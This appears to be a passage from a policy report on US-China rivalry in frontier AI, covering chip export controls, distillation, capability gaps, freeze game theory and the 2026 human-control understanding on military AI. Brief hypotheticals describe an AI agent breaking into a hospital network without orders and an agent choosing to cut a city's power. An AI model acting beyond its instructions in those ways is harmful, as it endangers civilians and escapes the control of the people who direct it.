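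Distrust would matter most if the two governments tried to compare their safeguards in detail. To prove that a model refuses dangerous requests, a government would have to disclose which requests it considers dangerous, and perhaps how much the model could help without its safeguards. The other government could use that information in a weapons programme, or see it as evidence that the first government has one. An exchange of testing methods, like the one Bessent described, would be safer, because each side could explain how it runs its tests without sharing the questions or the results.

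## The contest for the lead in frontier AI

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to cap the capabilities of its most advanced AI models. Both governments help their companies build better models, and the United States also restricts what Chinese companies can buy, rent and copy. These restrictions hold back a rival but leave the government that imposes them free to go ahead, so they are not restraint in the sense used so far.

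### How the United States protects its lead

In January 2025, President Trump made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, lists some of the orders that followed. In July 2025, Trump ordered faster permits for data centres and a programme to export American technology "from chips to models to standards". That November, he launched the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with companies and national laboratories to use AI in science.

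The government says on a second official site, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, that it is in "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The same day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

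While these policies speed up American companies, export controls slow down their Chinese competitors. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which American companies design. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the best ones to China.

In January 2026 the department loosened one restriction by allowing officials to license chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than Nvidia's newest products. Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, and it must show that Chinese orders will not cause American shortages. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. China gains computing power from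 these sales, but the cap reserves the larger share of each chip for American customers.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power China rents in 2026 at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, the Commerce Department confirmed in May that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever it operates. But Chinese companies could still use chips owned by others.

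An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 of its H100 chips would reach that threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a little from each. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above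 the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on to China, but it exempts many buyers with American headquarters. It also rescinds most of a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration, including a category for controlling exports of model weights. The Trump administration therefore removed a possible limit on American developers while tightening the limits on Chinese ones. In the same week, according to a news report by Udinmwen (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI.

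The third American measure concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). In an April memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "coordinated campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models. In September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of "industrial-scale" distillation. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

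An accusation of distillation does not itself stop anyone, but it encourages American companies to close suspicious accounts and gives officials grounds for sanctions. American companies can still distill their own models. Chinese companies also offer open models for anyone to use, and American developers build products on them, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

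The measures reduce American chip companies' sales and give Chinese customers more reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available. But no American laboratory has to train a smaller model because of these measures.

### How China tries to catch up

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. According to Hart, whose figures are hard to check, China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity for AI by 2030, supported by $532 billion in planned investment over five years. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the target would equal roughly ten million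 H100s. Hart also mentions a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia.

China has plenty of electricity for AI but is short of chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how the huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the US. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think export controls make it unlikely to catch up.

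In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the American data centre they rank as the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to distil American models. The technique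 appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and reuse it in training.

Washington's objections concern security as well as commerce. An earlier Reuters review, published by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation to build small, specialised systems that they can run on their own machines. A Fudan University commentary describes the American campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. Both concerns can be justified, since the same evidence of copying can support a security case and a trade case.

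China also objects to export controls in general. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. But in October 2025 China itself announced worldwide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*, China agreed to suspend these controls, and in exchange the United States suspended for one year, until 9 November 2026, a rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The two governments can therefore trade one control for another, though in this case Washington gave up a control to secure minerals rather than limits on Chinese AI.

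### How far behind China is

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American model on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

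Raschka compares open models with closed ones, so his figure measures the gap between the countries only if no Chinese company has a closed model better than China's open ones. He also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Among open models, China is ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, a longer lag than that of the best Chinese one.

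The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

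China is much further behind in computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The figures are based on where the chips are, so they would not include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

There is disagreement about how Chinese companies have stayed so close with so few chips. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that better engineering, algorithms and data also contributed. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, points out that Moonshot improved its model even after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation. This weakens the claim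 that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, but one model released a few months after that change is not enough evidence to resolve the dispute.

The answer affects how safe the American lead is. If Chinese companies mainly copy, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If the progress comes from better engineering, stricter controls might slow China without keeping it in second place. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months under the tighter controls.

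### How a freeze looks from ahead and from behind

A freeze on frontier capability could take at least two forms. In a freeze in place, each country stops where it is, so the leader keeps its lead. Under a common ceiling, nobody may exceed the best existing model, but the country behind is allowed to catch up. If the true gap is near Raschka's figure, China might reach that ceiling within months.

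A calculation with hypothetical values shows why the two governments would judge these offers differently. Suppose the United States is 3 months ahead, and for each month of lead, the country in front gains 1 point and the other loses 1 point. Each country also gains s points from stopping, which is the value of avoiding the dangers minus the benefits of the better models it gives up. A government accepts a freeze if it expects to do worse by competing. The table shows the value that s must exceed for a government to accept.

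| Expected American lead if competition continues | US, freeze in place | China, freeze in place | US, common ceiling | China, common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 9 months | 6 | −6 | 9 | −9 |
| Both expect 0 months | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| US expects 9, China expects 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

A government's interest in a freeze depends on where it expects the contest to go, as well as on who is ahead today. If the United States and China both expect the American lead to grow, China would accept a freeze even if its only benefit were to stop that growth, while the United States would accept one only if it strongly feared the technology. The United States would be glad to freeze the gap if both expected China to catch up.

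If the two governments agree about the future, their thresholds for either kind of freeze add up to zero. Any shared benefit from stopping would then be enough for a deal, as long as the side that wants the freeze more could compensate the other. If each government is optimistic about its own chances, the thresholds add up to 9, and a modest shared fear is no longer enough. For example, if American officials trust their export controls and Chinese officials trust their engineers, both could refuse a freeze that would leave both countries better off.

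Export controls, if they work, also give Washington less reason to accept a freeze, because they increase the lead it can expect from further competition. They give Beijing more reason to accept one, but Beijing would be accepting a gap that American policy had widened, and it could easily see the freeze as another export control. A common ceiling would ease that suspicion but reduce the American lead.

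The calculation gives every month of lead equal value. But if either government believes that the first country to build some future system will dominate permanently, the last few months would be worth far more than the first few, and neither form of freeze would look safe to the country that expects to win.

### Whether Beijing wants to reach the frontier first

Some analysts think China's leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building the most capable model first. If they are right, the United States is racing for a lead that is not China's main goal.

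Chinese policy gives this view considerable support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. At the Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi stressed practical applications alongside self-reliance. The documents that Reuters reviewed also show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing, where a small model can be enough for tasks such as inspecting parts.

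There is also an economic argument for this strategy. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in knowledge "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". If so, a country could gain most of the economic benefit of AI while staying a few months behind. Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity supports this, since countries gained from electricity mainly by using it widely.

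Some Chinese behaviour fits too. She Zongming notes that from late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which put speed and low cost ahead of maximum ability. If Hart is right that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they can get them, those buyers are giving up computing power that could help them reach the frontier sooner. A government determined to reach the frontier first would probably want its laboratories to buy every H200 they could.

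China's official ambitions count against this view. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which requires more than adopting other people's inventions. According to She Zongming, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on one index and scored 65.7 on a difficult coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Beijing has not stopped companies from pursuing such ambitions, although these can exceed the government's own.

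China's spending on computing is harder to interpret. A country needs data centres both to train a frontier model and to run cheap models for a billion people. Cottier and Bye found that the servers at Huawei's site suit both purposes.

The larger difficulty is that China cannot currently choose freely. It has a fraction of America's computing power, so concentrating on cheap models and factories would be sensible even if its leaders badly wanted to be first. China could also be avoiding American chips as part of a plan for a longer race, accepting a slower start so that Washington cannot cut off its supplies later. There is therefore good evidence that deployment is Beijing's present priority, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would decline the lead if it could get it.

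A Chinese preference for deployment would make some limits easier to negotiate. Beijing might accept a cap on the largest training runs if it could keep buying chips and improving small models. It would have little reason to accept a limit on chips, which would hurt factories and hospitals as much as frontier laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warned about the idea of a race, and American controls meant to slow China could help lead it to race if they spread that idea.

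### What would separate deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma

American officials say plainly that they want to lead. If they mean it, Washington prefers its own lead to mutual restraint and would compete even if it expected China to hold back. That preference is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition, and a deadlock, in which it prefers mutual competition. Promises to win the race don't show which applies, because they don't cover the case where nobody races.

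Other American actions are only slightly more informative. The sale of H200s shows that Washington will give up some of its lead for other benefits, such as revenue for American companies. The administration has not publicly offered to lift any chip control in return for a Chinese limit on training. One would expect this in a deadlock, but a government that wanted mutual restraint and saw no way to verify it might also have made no offer.

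In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released major new models, while Chinese companies released no flagship models. She Zongming remarks that American companies were calling for brakes on frontier AI at the same time. The releases are rough evidence that American developers do not compete only out of fear of China. But the companies were also competing with one another, so little can be inferred about what their government would do if China stopped.

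China's ranking is even less clear because it has not had a lead to give up. Its objections to export controls show that it does not want to be the only country held back, but a state in any of the four games would object to that. China could support equal limits now and stop supporting them once it was ahead.

A government's demands in return for stopping would be better evidence of its preferences. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for inspectors, records of chips and early warning of cheating, while one in a deadlock would ask for compensation, such as a trade concession. A Chinese demand for access to chips as well as proof of American compliance would be harder to classify, because the chips could be compensation for stopping or a way to make the limits equal.

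If researchers found a reliable way to detect large training runs without exposing a laboratory's secrets, a government in a prisoner's dilemma should have a new reason to negotiate, but a government in a deadlock should not. If a government spent money on such methods before any agreement existed, that would suggest it wants at least the option of mutual restraint.

The clearest test would be to offer each government the terms that suit it best. The United States would be offered a verified freeze that preserves its lead, and China a verified common ceiling with enough chips to reach it. If a government refused its offer and could not point to a gap in the verification or a danger from the inspections, it would probably be in a deadlock.

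## Whether narrow limits can hold while the contest goes on

The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in any major military action that uses AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His remarks are the clearest official statement so far that a government can want mutual restraint on one use of AI and a lead in the technology as a whole.

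The Biden administration had said something similar in 2024, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear weapons as proof that the two countries could manage risk "even with the competition". But The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that neither country had seemed about to hand over control. Competition is more likely to threaten a limit that requires a country to give something up.

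### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua put the AI items seventh in its list of eight outcomes.

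Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's list, however, refers only to "AI". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that during the visit Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

Trump and Xi repeated these positions in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means.

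Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, and neither government appears to have published a text of it. Xi's appeal covers all AI, civilian and military, but does not specify who must approve what. The 2024 nuclear pledge was firmer, because both governments published the same sentence. Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

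Bessent's wording is vague. He said people should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. In a later answer he mentioned only major operations, which he said should not begin "without a human being involved". Four hypothetical cases show how little his wording might rule out.

| Case | Is it major? | Is a human involved? |
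|---|---|---|
| A ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically | Probably not | Yes, in switching the system on |
| An officer launches a drone swarm that picks its own targets | Depends on the size of the attack | Yes, at the launch |
| An AI agent, told to weaken an enemy's air defences, decides to cut a city's power | Probably | Yes, in giving the instruction |
| A president chooses among nuclear options that software has drafted | Yes | Yes |

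Both governments could say that all four cases comply with the understanding. It would clearly rule out a machine that starts a war without anyone's order, but neither government is known to want such a machine.

### How competition could undo narrow limits

Limits on launch automation look secure in the two-state model because n, a state's own net risk from going ahead, is high. But n depends on how well the machines work and how much leaders trust them. If better AI lowered n from 6 to 4 while the other values stayed the same, the issue would become an assurance game, and if n then fell to 1, it would become a prisoner's dilemma. Progress in frontier AI could therefore make inspectors essential to a limit that previously needed none.

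General-purpose models make this change hard to notice. An army might first use a commercial model to summarise reports, then to rank threats, and later to propose targets. Each new version would do all three jobs better, even if the developer had meant the improvements for programmers and hospitals. Human control could shrink without any official deciding to reduce it. A rival could not see the shift from outside either, because the army would use the same software to summarise reports and to propose targets.

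A state could keep AI models out of weapons and command posts altogether, but it would then lose the harmless uses too. It could also write restrictions into its contracts with developers, though the Pentagon has resisted such restrictions.

Speed puts more direct pressure on human approval. Suppose that 60 enemy drones approach a base and an operator needs 45 seconds to check each one before approving an attack on it, for a total of 45 minutes of work. The base needs five operators if the drones arrive over ten minutes, and 45 if they all arrive within one minute. A rival with faster or more numerous drones can therefore make human approval impractical without breaking any agreement.

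The base's commander might keep a person involved by having an officer approve the whole defence in advance instead of each attack. This would still fit Bessent's phrase about *launching* a major operation, which applies only to the start. A rule requiring approval of every target would protect more people, but it would be the first rule a hard-pressed army abandoned.

For nuclear forces, the threat could come from a use of AI that no pledge covers. A state that expects its submarines and mobile missiles to survive a first strike can afford to wait before it retaliates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who fear that AI could find these weapons, or make possible a missile defence that nothing gets through. Imagine a state with four submarines at sea. If an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all four is 1 in 10,000.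 If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 70 per cent, the chance of finding all four rises to 24 per cent. (This treats the searches as independent. A new kind of sensor might expose the whole fleet at once.)

A government in that position might plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, give junior commanders authority to fire, or build an automatic system for retaliation. Only the automatic system would break a promise of human control, but all three would make an accidental war more likely.

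James Fearon, whose theory of war appeared earlier, doubts the premise, arguing that the owners of these weapons could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The *Triple Risk* paper replies that unjustified fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. That is a good answer about the danger of war, but it also means that governments could reduce the danger partly by showing that their forces remain hard to find.

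Governments can also weaken limits by trading them away. Talks about chips have long been mixed with talks about farm goods and minerals. After meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump said China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, and he announced Chinese soybean purchases at the same time (Fortune, 2025). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found that Beijing used the May summit to try to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Trump has also called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" (Heritage Foundation, 2026), and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion.

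If the United States is willing to bargain away its chip controls in trade talks, they are a poor foundation for a limit on AI. China could not tell whether an American concession on chips would outlast the next tariff dispute, and American laboratories could not plan around a control that might disappear. A government angry about tariffs could also suspend an AI agreement in retaliation, which is just as serious a problem. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

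Suppose an AI limit, a tariff cut and a minerals deal each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year. By itself, the AI limit has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year. If the failure of any one deal ends all three, the AI limit's chance falls to 73 per cent.

Linkage also has an advantage, because a side that cheats has more to lose. In the earlier example of repeated competition, with an even chance of detection, restraint could hold only if each side gave the next period a weight of at least 0.57. If a side that cheated also lost a trade deal worth 2 points a period, a weight of 0.44 would be enough. Linkage therefore helps most when the trade deal is secure, and the deal between the United States and China is not.

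### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union reached two narrow agreements in the summer of 1963, during a nuclear build-up. In the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, American officials had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

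The hotline proved useful, though it did not limit any weapon. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war.

Under the test ban, the superpowers permanently stopped testing in the open air, and radioactive fallout declined. But they moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American arsenal, already at about 28,000, kept growing until 1967. France and China refused to join, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

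Negotiators originally wanted to ban all tests. They failed because scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. Washington insisted on about seven inspections a year, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The final treaty left out underground tests, so each side could check compliance from outside with its own instruments. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but it also means the two governments chose a limit they could verify over one that would have slowed the arms race.

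The treaty may even have helped the competition to continue. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff and doubtful senators, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. A government that accepts a narrow limit on AI might make a similar concession at home, such as promising its military more money for the systems the limit allows.

An earlier attempt at restraint had failed. From November 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing under separate declarations, without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history within two months. The Shenzhen understanding resembles that moratorium more than the later treaty, because it too rests on each side's statements. The comparison does not prove that a written text makes restraint last, because the moratorium also covered all tests, whereas the treaty let the superpowers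 continue underground.

For AI, the precedents support a channel for communicating about incidents better than a promise of human control over weapons. Other countries can collect the debris from an atmospheric nuclear test, but human approval of a drone attack leaves no such evidence. The 1963 agreements show that rivals can keep a narrow bargain through decades of hostility, but they give little reason to expect such a bargain to slow the larger contest.

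### Channels and shared definitions

An AI incident channel could prevent misunderstandings about software, as the hotline did about Johnson's aircraft. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital network without anyone ordering it to. If Washington says nothing, Beijing may mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent this, especially if it included the addresses of the servers the agent was using so that Chinese engineers could block them.

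But in 1967 Moscow could watch where the American aircraft went. A government that receives a warning about software would have less evidence for checking it, and a real attacker could falsely claim an accident. The channel also works only if companies quickly tell their own government about an accident and that government is willing to admit it to its rival.

Opinions of the new talks vary. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project after the May summit analysed the "uncertain promise" of its channels. According to Fudan University, the same summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu, but some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating.

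Shared definitions would give these groups something to work on. Inspectors cannot look for violations until governments agree on what counts as one. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps towards agreed uses of AI in national security. The two governments could replace the word "major" with a short list of actions that need a person's explicit order, such as attacks on early-warning satellites or nuclear command networks. Both sides have strong reasons to avoid a mistake there, and neither would have to give up its drones. If the list worked, they could add to it later.

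### Two arguments against racing

*Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argue that the contest itself is the main danger and that narrow limits would therefore not be enough. The two papers are not independent, because Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the first and then co-wrote the second with Matthew Rendall.

*Against racing to AGI* defines a racing state as one whose AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. American policy largely fits this description, although the *Triple Risk* paper points out that selling H200 chips to China does not.

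The case for racing depends on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A state that alone controls it could dominate all others.
- A country's security depends on who gets that power.
- Other states are racing or soon will be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake. The leader might lose control of a system it built in a hurry, or a rival might start a war to stop the leader from finishing. They then question whether AGI would bring domination and whether others are racing.

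In the standard version of the game described earlier, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's revised version raises mutual restraint to 5, which makes the contest an assurance game. If the numbers are taken literally, a state should then hold back once it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will, though the paper warns that only the order of the values matters. The choice now depends on each side's confidence in the other, which a narrow agreement that both sides keep could raise and a new chip control or a vow to win could lower.

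The effect is probably small for the agreements reached so far, because they have required little sacrifice. The paper acknowledges that racing may be warranted if the other side is certain to race. Even with the new payoffs, a state that expects a race gets 2 by joining it and 0 by staying out. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on what China intends, and there is little evidence about that.

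The *Triple Risk* paper describes three dangers for a state that races to develop AI: its rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The paper also questions whether every nuclear power would keep its pledge of human control, because automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, this limit, though the narrowest and easiest, could fail first in the country that is losing the wider contest.

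A race could cause a war because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might look at the same models and each conclude that it would win. But Rendall and his co-authors see reasons to doubt that either would attack to stop the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

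Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead makes AI safer because the country in front can "cash in" some of it by pausing to fix problems. The *Triple Risk* paper replies that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. The second objection is stronger, because a government that treats its lead as the goal will be reluctant to give any of it up, and if the lead is only about three months, there is little time for a pause.

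### Research that rivals could share

Rendall and his co-authors think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed. If it did, whichever country first deployed a superintelligent system would be more likely to know how to control it. But they also expect a race to encourage secrecy, which would make joint research harder.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research rivals could cooperate on with the least risk to national security. It considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and work on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

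These areas come out well because a method for proving how much computing power a data centre has used need not teach anyone to build a better model, and a common procedure for reporting accidents reveals even less. By contrast, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon.

The Cold War offers a precedent for working on verification before there is a treaty to verify. In 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. Their governments could not agree on the inspections it required, but seismologists kept improving their methods. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the US Senate approved two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Researchers on AI verification would have to work much faster, because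 the models they want to check change every few months.
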